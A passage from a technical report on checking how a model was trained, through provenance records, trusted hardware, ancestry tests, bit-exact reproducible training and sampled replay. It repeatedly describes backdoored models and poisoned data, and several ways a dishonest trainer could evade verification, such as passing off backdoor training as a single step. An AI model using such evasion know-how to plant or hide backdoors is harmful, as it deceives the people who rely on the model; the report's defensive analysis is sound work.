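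SLSA describes level 3 as preventing tampering by insiders, but its verification guidance excludes malicious insiders at the build platform. Level 3 therefore protects against an engineer who can only submit training jobs, but not against an administrator who controls the platform. If Roadview trains on its own cluster, its own administrators have that control, so a customer who worries that the company itself is dishonest gains little from the record, whatever level Roadview claims.

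### A record from a separate build service

Roadview could instead hand its code and data to an outside service, which would run the training and sign the record. To lie about the run, Roadview would then need to break into the service or get help from its staff. But the service would see Roadview's data, which the company may want to keep private.

Google named Google Cloud Build, GitHub Actions and GitLab CI as existing services that meet SLSA's requirements. It called them a simple solution for training that doesn't need graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips. Training most encoders worth downloading does need such chips, so these services are better suited to converting a finished encoder to another format, which ordinary processors can often do.

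Renting GPUs from a cloud company does not have the same effect, because the trainer still controls the software on the machines and writes the record. SLSA makes a similar distinction for GitHub Actions, which can run a job on GitHub's machines or on the user's own. Trusting GitHub's machines gives a customer no reason to trust the user's, so each should have its own builder identity.

### How a processor can sign for a training run

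A trusted execution environment is a protected area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can protect a whole virtual machine in this way. A trainer could use one to produce evidence about a run as follows:

1. The trainer packages the training program and the software it needs. The processor loads the package into protected memory and computes a digest of it, called a measurement.
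2. The program creates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the protected memory.
3. The program asks the processor for a report that contains the measurement and a digest of the public key. If a verifier is waiting, the report also includes a random number that she has just chosen, so that nobody can answer her with an old report.
4. The processor signs the report with a key that belongs to that machine. A certificate from the manufacturer vouches for the machine's key, and a chain of certificates leads back to the manufacturer's own root key.
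5. The program trains the encoder, computes digests of everything it read and of the finished weights, and signs a provenance record with the private key from step 2.

The customer checks the certificates up to the manufacturer's root key and confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked any of them. She then compares the measurement with the one she expects and uses the public key to verify the provenance record. If every check passes, a program she can identify wrote the record, and Roadview's administrators had no opportunity to edit it.

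The measurement is only a digest, so she also needs to know which program it represents. Ideally, the trainer publishes the source code, and someone independent rebuilds the package and gets the same measurement. Someone should also read the code, because if the program lets an administrator log in and run commands, he can alter the weights during training and the report will still be valid.

The measurement does not cover data that the program reads later. The program has to compute the digests of that data itself, and they will be just as accurate for a poisoned dataset. But the hardware can force a dishonest trainer to put the backdoor into the recorded code, data or starting weights, where someone may find it.

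GPUs complicate this arrangement because they do most of the arithmetic in training. A report from the main processor covers the program that sends work to the GPU, but not necessarily what the GPU does with it. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs since the H100 can produce their own signed reports, so a verifier can check both reports. If the GPU is older or has this feature switched off, the verifier lacks evidence about the GPU's part of the training.

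### How Atlas uses trusted hardware

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines protected environments with provenance records covering a model's whole life, from data preparation to deployment. All three authors work at Intel Labs, and their prototype uses Intel's TDX.

A small program runs beside each stage of the work. Before the stage begins, it computes digests of the inputs, has them verified, and checks the measurement of the environment. When the stage ends, it signs a record of the inputs, outputs and operations with a key generated inside the protected environment. Each record includes digests of the records for its inputs, which links the stages into a chain.

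The program sends its records to a public log that extends Rekor, the log Sigstore uses for signatures. The log also holds the digests of approved datasets, models and software. A verifier first checks the signatures and compares the digests with the approved ones, then examines the hardware reports, and finally follows the chain back as far as her rules require.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested the Atlas prototype on two fine-tuning jobs. One used BERT, a text encoder, and the other used a reranker, which judges how well passages answer a query. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test. For BERT, most of the added time was spent writing the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half.

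Spoczynski and colleagues describe these measurements as preliminary, and cite an earlier system that fine-tuned language models such as Llama 2 inside Intel's protected environments with less than 10% overhead. Feng and colleagues reported a contrastive training run of 48 hours for one backdoored encoder, to which an 8% overhead would add just under four hours. However, neither of the Atlas tests resembled such a run, because both began with an already trained model. The prototype also does not coordinate protected environments on several machines, which training a large encoder would require, and Spoczynski and colleagues say that support for GPU reports is still a problem.

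Atlas counts the trainer among its possible attackers. It aims to expose a trainer who hides a dependency by recording a digest of everything that enters a monitored stage. But if the trainer poisons the pictures before the first monitored stage, the record shows no trace of the change. The poisoned dataset is recorded as the input, and could even become the approved one.

### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

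Atlas assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it excludes physical attacks. That assumption became harder to defend in 2025, when academic researchers published several attacks on protected environments from Intel and AMD. The attacker must attach fairly cheap equipment to the server's memory, which requires physical access. Some attacks let him forge reports, so a customer could receive a valid signature for a program that never ran in a protected environment.

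Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. This exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the company controls access to the building and has little reason to attack its own customers.

A signed report is less convincing when the trainer owns the servers, because the trainer can open them whenever it likes and is the party whose claims the report is supposed to check. The report is more convincing if the servers belong to a cloud company, since a dishonest trainer would then need that company's help or a way into its building. The customer therefore needs to know where the servers were, which a signed report may not show.

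### Comparing the three sources

The table shows whether checking the record would expose each attack. The trainer's own record comes from a level 3 platform that the trainer runs. The last column is for the case where the reports cover the GPUs and someone has read the measured program.

| Attack | Trainer's own record | Separate build service | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer alters the weights after training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
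| An administrator of the trainer's machines alters the weights during training | No | Yes, because the run takes place elsewhere | Yes, barring a physical attack |
| The trainer lies about how it trained the encoder | No | Yes, unless the service helps | Yes, barring a physical attack |
| Staff at the build service alter the weights | Does not arise | No | Yes, barring a physical attack |
| Someone poisons the data or starting weights before the run | No | No | No |

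Running a build service on trusted hardware would give stronger protection than using either alone, because a dishonest trainer would need an accomplice at the service who could also carry out a physical attack.

Even the strongest record helps with the last row only by identifying the data and starting weights that somebody should inspect. It also does not prove the match claim.

### When someone converts or fine-tunes the encoder

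Customers often use an encoder that has been converted to another file format, quantised (stored with fewer bits per weight to save memory) or fine-tuned for a new task. Each of these alterations produces a different digest. Because in-toto matches files purely by digest, the original record no longer applies, even if the altered encoder behaves almost identically.

Whoever made the change can repair the chain with another record, which lists the old file as an input and the new file as the output. Suppose a city's traffic department fine-tunes Roadview's encoder on local signs, and a company called Smallnet then quantises the result:

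| Step | Signer | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Roadview | `signs-v3` (c51d90…), starting weights (e8a377…) | 9f2c44… |
| Fine-tuning | Traffic department | Roadview's encoder (9f2c44…), local pictures (70be12…) | d4419c… |
| Quantisation | Smallnet | Fine-tuned encoder (d4419c…) | 3ad806… |

A customer who downloads Smallnet's version computes its digest, 3ad806…, and finds the record that lists it as an output. That record leads her to d4419c…, and the next one to 9f2c44…. If any record is missing, she cannot connect her file to Roadview's training run.

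The customer now depends on three signers instead of one. Smallnet could plant a backdoor while quantising the encoder and still issue a record with the correct input and output digests. If the record gives the exact tool, version and settings, she can check this step with fairly little effort by repeating the quantisation, as Liu and Tsai did for language models. She could also avoid relying on Smallnet by quantising the fine-tuned encoder herself.

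The fine-tuning step is harder to check because repeating it takes more computing and the local pictures may be private. It is also more dangerous, since the department could add a backdoor or unknowingly activate a dormant one of the kind Jin and colleagues built.

A signer can still change their account later if the records are linked only by file digest. Roadview could issue a second record for 9f2c44… that names a different dataset, and the chain in the table would fit either record. Atlas prevents this by including each record's digest in the next record. If the traffic department did the same, its record would point to the exact statement it had checked.

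Bills of materials can also describe these relationships. CycloneDX has a field for a model's ancestors, and the OWASP CycloneDX guide recommends listing each quantised file as its own component. Its example is a repository with several quantised versions of a language model whose original is published elsewhere. But without digests for both the ancestor and the new file, such an entry is only a claim about where the model came from.

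### Inferring ancestry from the weights

Many altered encoders come with no record of what they derive from. The weights themselves can provide evidence, because fine-tuning usually changes them only a little. An investigator can take the same layer from two encoders, treat the weights $W$ and $W'$ as two long lists of numbers, and compute their cosine similarity:

$$s(W,W')=\frac{\sum_i W_iW'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i W_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i {W'_i}^2}}$$

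The result will be close to 1 if one encoder is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the other, and usually close to 0 if the two were trained from independent random weights. For two unrelated lists of a million random numbers with an average of zero, it would typically be about 0.001 above or below 0.

This simple test is easy to defeat because someone can reorder a network's units, and the connections between them, without changing its outputs. An investigator then has to match the units before comparing the weights. Spoczynski and colleagues suggest adding a related technique, neural fingerprinting, to Atlas because it could track a model through fine-tuning, which file digests cannot do.

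Ancestry evidence can show that a record is false. If Roadview claims that it trained its encoder from random weights, but the encoder closely resembles a public one with a known backdoor, the customer has good reason to reject the claim. The evidence can also support a true claim that an encoder derives from CLIP.

The provenance record cannot show that nobody planted a backdoor along the way. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted one in Phi-2, a language model with 2.78 billion parameters, by changing roughly 5,600 of them, or about 0.0002%. This took 332 seconds. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next word or word fragment matched the original's at every position tested.

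An ancestry test would identify the altered model as a descendant of Phi-2 with great confidence. Even if all 5,600 numbers had changed sign and kept their size, the whole model's similarity to the original would be about 0.999996, assuming the numbers were of typical size. The experiment did not cover image encoders, but BadEncoder also starts from a clean encoder's weights, so the encoders it produces would probably pass as ordinary descendants too.

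A genuine ancestor may also have had a backdoor, which its descendants can inherit. Tanveer treats authenticating a model's source and auditing its behaviour as separate questions, and ancestry is part of the first.

An exact comparison with a trusted original reveals more than a similarity score. When Tanveer compared the altered Phi-2 with the original, the changes stood out as a large outlier. After fine-tuning, however, nearly every weight may differ.

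## Repeating the training run bit for bit

A customer can verify the match claim by running the published recipe herself instead of relying on a provenance record. This is difficult because ordinary training software rarely produces the same weights twice.

### Reproducible builds in ordinary software

Software developers face a similar problem. Anyone can read a program's published source code, but people run a compiled file. An attacker who controls the machine that compiles it can add malicious code that isn't in the source. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and instructions gets an identical file. Several people can then compile the program independently and compare digests. An attacker would have to compromise all their machines or a tool they share to escape notice.

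Software builds usually fail to reproduce for small reasons, such as a date stamp in the file or the order in which a computer lists the source files, and developers can fix these one at a time. Training is harder to reproduce because it consists of an enormous number of rounded calculations, and each step starts from the result of the one before.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) applies the idea of reproducible builds to AI and treats bit-exact reproducibility as a tractable engineering problem. The evidence it cites comes from running finished models. For example, Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from 1,000 repeated runs of one language model.

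*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild a language model with 150 million parameters from a public recipe. With the same seed, the starting weights matched the published ones exactly, but the trained weights did not. Partway through training, two new runs with the same seed, code and settings were 1.12 apart on the paper's measure of distance, and a new run and the published run were 1.15 apart. Runs with different seeds were 1.41 apart, so using the same seed brought the weights only somewhat closer.

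If the customer accepted any weights within a margin wide enough to cover rounding differences, almost any backdoor would get through. Tanveer's backdoor in Phi-2, for example, changed only about 0.0002% of the parameters. The customer therefore needs an exact match, or some other way to tell rounding differences from tampering.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers store most numbers in training with a fixed number of digits and round after nearly every operation. The result of a sum can then depend on how the computer groups the terms. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with three numbers in FP16, a common 16-bit format:

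$$(65504+(-65504))+1=0+1=1$$

$$65504+((-65504)+1)=65504+(-65504)=0$$

In the second line, $(-65504)+1$ is exactly $-65503$. FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the computer rounds the sum to the nearest available value, $-65504$, and the 1 is lost.

Training involves many long sums. A GPU splits each sum into thousands of parts that it adds up in parallel, and software usually chooses the split for speed. Some software adds partial results to the total in whatever order they arrive, so two runs on the same GPU can differ.

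GPUs also differ in how they add. Badash and colleagues found that the matrix units of NVIDIA's Ampere chips add eight products to the running total and then add the next eight. The newer Hopper units add all 16 at once and keep one more bit of precision. In another of their examples, multiplying the same two lists of four numbers gave 0 on an L40S GPU and 0.0020 on an A100.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, describe several other causes:

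- **Multiplying and adding.** A chip can compute $a\times b+c$ in one operation and round once, or in two operations and round twice. Compilers make different choices for different chips.
- **Numbers close to zero.** Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default.
- **Random numbers.** The sequence from a given seed differs between types of chip, and on an NVIDIA GPU it can also depend on how the software divides the work.
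- **Data order.** Ordinary data loaders hand out examples in an order that depends on how many GPUs share the work, so adding a machine changes which examples the model sees in each step.

Small differences grow because every step builds on the last one. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model for 200 steps, once on an AMD GPU and once on an NVIDIA GPU, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. With the manufacturers' standard software, the training losses differed from the first step on. On web text, the median difference was 0.75% and the largest was 13.34%. These runs used 4-bit numbers, which make training more sensitive to rounding. Before any training, splitting the model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many predictions in the 4-bit format as in a 16-bit one.

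### Repeatable on one machine or on any machine

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility, which people often confuse. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. A bitwise reproducible computation gives the same bits on different hardware, such as two models of GPU. A training run can therefore be deterministic on the supplier's GPUs and still produce different weights on a customer's.

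Most frameworks have a deterministic mode. In PyTorch, this mode uses repeatable versions of operations and stops with an error if an operation has none. But Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that PyTorch guarantees repeatable results only for one release on one platform. They estimate the overhead of fixing the order of additions at up to 20%.

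That overhead is shrinking. *DASH* (2026) describes a way to schedule part of deterministic training for language models that makes that part up to 1.28 times faster. It also describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, mainly because engineers can diagnose a failed run more easily if they can repeat it.

Determinism may be enough to reproduce a training run if the customer can rent the same equipment. When Rhyner and colleagues repeated a run on the same two-GPU setup, they got identical results even without their method. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that separate GPUs of the same model also gave identical bits when running finished models. The tests held the software, the number format and the division of work between GPUs fixed.

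A supplier who wants a training run to be repeatable bit for bit should record the GPU model, the number of GPUs, how they shared the work, and the exact version of every library. The customer can then match that setup. Repeating the run will become harder as the hardware goes out of use.

### How Gensyn trained Open-1B

In September 2026 the company Gensyn published Open-1B, a 1.61-billion-parameter language model designed so others could check its training on different hardware. Gensyn released the training data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a program for replaying any step. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's state, the running averages that help determine each update. The run took 80,957 steps and used 400 billion tokens.

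Every operation in training goes through RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations. RepOps adds numbers in the same order on every chip and always rounds after multiplying and again after adding. It treats extremely small numbers as zero on every chip, because Apple's GPUs do not reliably preserve them. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result does not depend on which chip computes it or how many chips share the work.

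Open-1B's starting weights come from its single training seed, 42, so an auditor who trusts the random number generator can rule out a planted first layer of the kind Bogdanov and colleagues describe.

Gensyn also had to make the order of the data independent of the cluster. Its data loader builds one sequence for the whole run:

1. A random-number generator that depends only on the training seed chooses which source, such as web pages or computer code, supplies the next document.
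2. Other generators shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. Their seeds combine the training seed with a digest of the source's name and similar fixed information.
3. The loader joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into windows $W_0, W_1, W_2,\dots$ of 4,097 tokens each.
4. If the cluster has $R$ GPUs, window $W_m$ goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder when $m$ is divided by $R$.

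Window 60 goes to GPU 12 in a cluster of 48 GPUs and to GPU 4 in a cluster of eight. If the overall batch size is the same, the window contains the same text and belongs to the same training step in both clusters.

At every step, Gensyn's software also computed digests of the data, the weights, the optimizer's state and the gradients, which the optimizer uses to update the weights. An auditor can compare against these digests between checkpoints, though they did not themselves make the run reproducible.

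### Replaying a cluster's step on one device

The cluster had six machines with eight GPUs each. In the main stage of training, each GPU processed six small batches per step. The audit program does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn:

1. It loads a checkpoint and finds the corresponding place in the data sequence.
2. It takes the first GPU's six batches, computes the gradient for each and adds them up in order.
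3. It does the same for the other GPUs in that machine, adding each result to a running total in a fixed order.
4. It repeats this for every machine and combines the six totals in the same pairs as the cluster did: $((1+2)+(3+4))+(5+6)$.
5. It updates the weights, computes the digests and compares them with the published ones.

To compute an average, an ordinary processor divides the sum by the number of items, while NVIDIA's software multiplies the sum by one over that number. The results can differ in the last bit, so Gensyn made both the cluster and the replay multiply.

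The main obstacle is time rather than memory, since a single device needs only a few partial totals at once. At the speed Gensyn measured for one machine, one H100 would take about 15 minutes to compute a main-stage step. To check step 5,037, an auditor would have to start from the checkpoint at step 5,000 and compute 37 steps, which would take a little over nine hours. Replaying the whole run on one H100 would take about 2.4 years, and a cheaper GPU would need longer. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to check different steps and together cover the run.

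A customer with a cluster like Gensyn's could repeat the whole run in about a month. The original took 27.8 days of active training, or roughly 32,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $80,000 at an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour.

Proof that Gensyn trained the model exactly as declared comes from replaying the steps and getting the published digests. Donaghy and colleagues claim that one final hash is enough, but a dishonest trainer could publish a hash of anything. A complete replay would detect changes to the finished weights or the use of undisclosed data, but not poisoning of the declared dataset.

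Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, and after each restart Gensyn compared the digests of repeated steps with the earlier ones. But Donaghy and colleagues report no outside audit. Rhyner and colleagues note that the Open-1B paper reports no replay on a different number of devices, though the design should allow it.

An auditor also has to trust the RepOps library, which Donaghy and colleagues call proprietary. If she cannot read its code, she cannot be sure that it performs the stated calculations or compares the digests correctly. The best safeguard would be a second, independently written implementation that produces the same bits.

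### What Open-1B's reproducibility cost

Gensyn measured training speed, in thousands of tokens per second, in ordinary PyTorch and in RepOps, using the same model design and data order.

| Software and number format | 8 GPUs | 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288 | 1,136 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23.6 | 129.1 |
| RepOps, mainly 8-bit | 42.1 | 217.5 |
| RepOps, mainly 8-bit, with digests at every step | 40.0 | 169.4 |

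The headline figure, that RepOps is 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than PyTorch, compares RepOps in 8-bit arithmetic with PyTorch in 16-bit arithmetic and leaves out the digests. With both in 16-bit arithmetic, RepOps was 8.8 times slower on 48 GPUs and 12.2 times slower on eight. With the 8-bit format and digests that Gensyn used, RepOps was about 6.7 times slower on 48 GPUs. Training Open-1B on 400 billion tokens took 29.5 days, including interruptions, while PyTorch could have processed the same tokens in about four days.

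Some of this extra time should be avoidable. Computing the digests took about six seconds per step because the software first moved the data from the GPUs to ordinary processors. Gensyn plans to compute them on the GPUs instead.

Open-1B also scored lower than a comparable open model, OLMo 2 1B, averaging 25.4 against 31.9 on one set of benchmarks. Donaghy and colleagues attribute this to training on a tenth as many tokens, which they partly blame on the slower software. The 8-bit arithmetic may also have contributed, since Open-1B's training loss came to differ by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit PyTorch version. The lower scores came from compromises Gensyn made in order to fix the order of additions, and the comparison does not suggest that the fixed order itself makes a model worse.

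### Making the order irrelevant

CertiSum, which Rhyner and colleagues published in November 2026, takes a different approach from RepOps. The order of addition affects the result only because the computer rounds along the way. If every partial sum is exact, any order gives the same answer on any chip.

CertiSum uses MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which groups of 32 numbers share a scale that is a power of two. Within one sum, the method can write every product as a whole number $a_kb_k$ times a common unit. GPUs normally add these products in a 32-bit format that represents whole numbers exactly up to $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million. Apart from some checks on extremely large and small values, the sum is therefore exact in every order if

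$$\sum_k |a_kb_k|<2^{24}$$

Checking this directly would take about as much work as the multiplication itself. CertiSum instead summarises each list of numbers once, recording the sum $L$ of their absolute values, the largest absolute value $M$, and the sum $Q$ of their squares. It then uses the bound

$$\sum_k |a_kb_k|\le\min\left\{L_aM_b,\ M_aL_b,\ \sqrt{Q_aQ_b}\right\}$$

For the lists $(3,-2,4)$ and $(5,1,-2)$, the true total is $15+2+8=25$, and the three bounds are 45, 32 and about 29.5. The smallest is far below $2^{24}$, so CertiSum can keep the GPU's fast result. If the smallest bound is too high, CertiSum tries two tighter but slower ones, and if those are also too high, it recomputes the result exactly.

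On educational web text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results needed no more than 24 bits. The saving is smaller than this suggests, because CertiSum sends some kinds of calculation, which make up 46% to 68% of the matrix arithmetic in a training step, straight to its slower exact routines.

CertiSum gave identical losses, weights and optimizer states on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs in the 200-step test that had previously given different losses. The results also matched between one GPU and four. In another test on AMD GPUs, Rhyner and colleagues changed the number of GPUs or the division of work every 40 steps, and the result still matched an uninterrupted run on one GPU.

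Compared with similar 4-bit training that allows rounding differences, CertiSum increased the time per step by 11.8% to 60.5% for the larger inputs and by up to 77.3% for smaller ones. Because 4-bit arithmetic is fast, CertiSum was still as fast as ordinary 16-bit training for the larger inputs, or up to 1.24 times faster. Training on computer code instead of web text increased the time per step by 16% to 22%, because more of the sums needed exact computation.

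These tests were short and started from pretrained language models. A supplier would also need recent GPUs that support the 4-bit format, and would have to accept any effect the format has on the encoder's accuracy.

### Cheaper methods that reproduce less

In October 2026 NVIDIA described deterministic training with Megatron Core, its software for training large models. Rhyner and colleagues list its overhead as just 2%, but they class it as repeatable only on the same hardware with the same division of work. This would suit a customer who can rent a matching cluster, but it would not let her replay the cluster's steps on a single GPU from another manufacturer.

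Hawkeye puts all the extra work on the auditor. The supplier trains with its usual software, and the auditor uses an ordinary processor to reproduce what the GPU's matrix units calculated. Badash and colleagues worked out the rules of these units by feeding them chosen numbers and observing which ones survived rounding. They wrote simulators of NVIDIA's units, and the simulators' results matched those of the real units in all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices.

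Hawkeye does not yet reproduce a training step. Badash and colleagues leave operations such as attention and convolution for later work, and their simulators are slow. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 40.6 to 52.5 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. They argue that an auditor can tolerate the slowness because she has to reproduce a computation only once. But by a rough estimate, one main-stage step of Open-1B contains as much arithmetic as 220,000 such multiplications, which would take about four months at that speed.

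The auditor also needs to know how the supplier's software split large matrices into pieces small enough for the matrix units. NVIDIA's library for this, cuBLAS, is closed-source, but Yang and colleagues reconstructed its order of operations by experiment. They matched its results bit for bit on three recent GPUs, apart from one bug they found in the library. Their work could fill part of the gap that Hawkeye leaves.

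| Method | What its designers reproduced | Hardware for the repeat | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B | Repeated steps after restarts of a full training run | By design, NVIDIA or Apple GPUs, or ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times the training time of 16-bit PyTorch, before digests |
| CertiSum | 200 training steps | AMD MI350X or NVIDIA GB200 GPUs | 11.8% to 60.5% over inexact 4-bit training, for larger inputs |
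| NVIDIA's Megatron Core | Repeated training with an unchanged setup | The same hardware and division of work | 2%, according to Rhyner and colleagues |
| Hawkeye | Matrix multiplications only | An ordinary processor | Nothing for the trainer, but about 41 to 53 seconds per large multiplication for the auditor |

### Replaying the training of an encoder

All four methods target language models or matrix multiplication in general, and contrastive training of an image encoder raises additional problems. With a language model like Open-1B, the loss on one text does not depend on the other texts in the batch, so the replay can process a few texts at a time and add up their gradients. SimCLR, by contrast, compares every picture in a batch with every other picture.

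For a batch of $N$ pictures, SimCLR makes $2N$ altered copies. If copies $i$ and $j$ come from the same picture, the loss for copy $i$ is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(z_i,z_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\big(s(z_i,z_k)/\tau\big)}$$

where $z_i$ is the list of numbers that the network produces for copy $i$, $s$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a fixed setting. The sum in the denominator covers all the other copies in the batch. With 4,096 pictures, there are 8,191 of them. If an auditor treated each group of 256 pictures as a separate batch to save memory, she would compare each copy with only 511 others. She would then be computing a different loss, so even perfect arithmetic would not give her the supplier's weights.

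She can still replay the step on a small device by processing the pictures twice. First, she runs them through the network in small groups and keeps only the final list of numbers for each picture. If each list has 128 numbers in a 32-bit format, the lists for the whole batch take up about 4 MB. She computes the loss from these lists and works out how each one should change. Then she runs each group through the network again to find the gradient for the weights. The extra pass adds perhaps a third to the computation. To get the same bits, she and the supplier must also add up the terms of the loss and the gradients in the same order.

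Many image encoders make this harder by using batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using their average and spread across a group of images. If each GPU calculated these statistics from its own images, the replay has to keep the same images together. If the GPUs pooled their statistics, the auditor has to process the whole batch one layer at a time and store the intermediate results. The recipe must therefore state which images shared a GPU and how the software calculated the statistics.

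Some contrastive methods, such as MoCo and BYOL, also carry a second network, whose weights are a running average of the main network's:

$$\bar\theta_t=m\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-m)\,\theta_t$$

Some training methods, including MoCo, keep a second network whose weights are a running average of the main network's. The update is $\bar\theta_t = m\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-m)\theta_t$, where $\theta_t$ is the main network's weights after step $t$, $\bar\theta_t$ is the second network's, and $m$ is just below 1. With $m=0.999$, the average from 1,000 steps earlier still accounts for about 37% of the current one. An auditor cannot recover this history from the main network's weights, so every checkpoint and digest must cover the second network too. For MoCo, she also needs the queue of embeddings from earlier batches. Some projects release the averaged network as the finished encoder, so she should check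 that the final digest belongs to the network she is going to use.

The pictures also have to match. Two versions of an image library can decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixels, and random cropping and recolouring change the pixels further. The supplier could publish the decoded pictures or specify the library version. It could also derive each crop from the seed, the step and the picture's position in the batch, much as RepOps derives random numbers from their position.

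None of the projects described here trained a contrastive image encoder. The nearest is a small network that classifies heart recordings, described in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (Shkolnikov, 2026). Shkolnikov replaced random starting weights with fixed mathematical patterns, kept the data in a set order and rewrote an operation that added numbers in an unpredictable order. Separate runs on the same hardware then gave identical weights. But the network has only 1.83 million parameters, and because it learned from labelled data, it avoided the problems of comparing images across a batch.

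Rhyner and colleagues also list EasyScale, a 2023 system that kept results consistent when the number of GPUs changed. They report an overhead of 236% for convolutional networks, a common design for image encoders, when training moved between different types of NVIDIA GPU. A vision transformer encoder might be easier to reproduce than a convolutional one, because it relies mainly on the same operations as a language model.

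If deterministic training slowed encoders as much as it slows language models, a full repeat would be practical for a small encoder. Repeating the 48-hour contrastive run that Feng and colleagues describe would take about 58 hours with a 20% overhead for deterministic training on matching hardware, or 10 to 14 days at Open-1B's slowdown. Most customers could not afford to repeat the run for an encoder like CLIP, even without any slowdown.

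## Verifying a training run without repeating all of it

A customer who cannot afford to repeat a whole training run can repeat a random sample of its steps. A small sample will expose a trainer who faked much of the run, but an attacker may be able to plant a backdoor by faking a single step.

### The odds of catching a false step

Suppose the trainer keeps a record of the weights before and after every step. A step is false if the declared code and data do not lead from the weights before it to the weights after it. The verifier replays each step with probability $p$ and compares her result with the record. If $k$ steps are false, the chance that she replays none of them is

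$$(1-p)^k$$

| False steps | Chance of missing them all, replaying 1% | Chance of missing them all, replaying 10% | Share to replay for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% | 3% |
| 300 | 5% | practically zero | 1% |

A trainer who skips a tenth of a 100,000-step run to save money leaves 10,000 false steps and has almost no chance of passing a check of even 1% of the steps.

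Replaying a sample of steps is much less likely to catch a backdoor. Some attacks need only a few poisoned examples, which could all fit in one batch. An engineer at Roadview, the hypothetical supplier, could also pause the run just before the end, spend a day running BadEncoder on the weights, and falsely record the entire change as one training step. A verifier who replays 1% of the steps would miss that step 99 times in 100.

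Besides the random steps, she should replay the steps that change the weights most, because a day of BadEncoder training probably moves them much further than an ordinary step does. She should also replay the last few steps, because an attacker who plants a backdoor early risks losing it in later training. He could avoid both checks by spreading the change over many ordinary-looking steps, but that raises $k$ and makes the random sample effective. The checks could still miss a backdoor like Tanveer's in Phi-2, which changed so few weights that the step containing it might not stand out.

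The formula also assumes that the trainer fixes the whole record before anyone chooses which steps to check. Otherwise he could compute those steps correctly and falsify others. Each step must start from exactly the weights that the previous one produced, and the last must produce the released file, or he could show correct steps from one run and release the model from another. The verifier must also be able to tell a false step from ordinary floating-point differences. Even if all these conditions hold, a replay will not detect poisoned images that belong to the declared dataset.

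### Proof-of-learning and forged logs

Hengrui Jia and colleagues (not the group behind BadEncoder) proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run and logs the data used between them. The verifier replays parts of the log and accepts them if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. According to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the verifier chooses the parts in which the weights changed most, on the assumption that honest training changes them gradually.

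The method is now mainly of historical interest. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) recount in *SciCheck* that later researchers showed a trainer can fake a log that passes the check for less than the real training would cost. A passing log is therefore weak evidence that the training took place.

Storage is a problem too. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that keeping every checkpoint for a network with only 500,000 parameters would take 3.8 GB, and the total grows in proportion to the model's size.

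### Proof-of-training-data and small additions

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data in 2023. The method works because a language model temporarily does unusually well on text it has just been trained on. The trainer hands over checkpoints and the data it claims to have used between them. The verifier runs the checkpoints on that data and looks for signs of recent memorisation. This takes far less computation than repeating the training.

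The test can support a claim that the trainer used certain data, but it is poor at showing that the trainer used nothing else. If Roadview trained on 100,000 declared pictures and 100 undeclared ones, the network would still show signs of training on the declared pictures. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) compared the test with their own method and found that the test could not reliably detect added data. They were promoting a competing method, but the weakness follows from how the test works. It matters here because an attacker who poisons a dataset usually adds to it.

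Contrastive training might also make the test less sensitive, because an encoder's loss on a picture depends partly on the random crop and the rest of the batch.

### Verde and disagreements between two trainers

Verde can catch a single false step without relying on a random sample to include it. It comes mostly from researchers at Gensyn, the company that later trained Open-1B. The customer gives the same training job to two companies and compares the digests of their results. If the digests match, she accepts the model. If they differ, at least one company made a mistake or cheated, and Verde lets her find out which without training anything herself.

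Both companies start from the same weights, so there must be a first step at which their results diverge. For a run of 100,000 steps, the search could go as follows:

1. Each company sends the digests of 20 checkpoints, saved every 5,000 steps. The customer finds the last one on which they agree.
2. Both companies replay the next 5,000 steps and send a digest for every 250.
3. They replay the 250 steps in which the digests diverge, then a stretch of about 13, until the customer has found the first disputed step.
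4. Each company lists every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, with digests of its inputs and outputs. The customer finds the first entry on which the lists differ.
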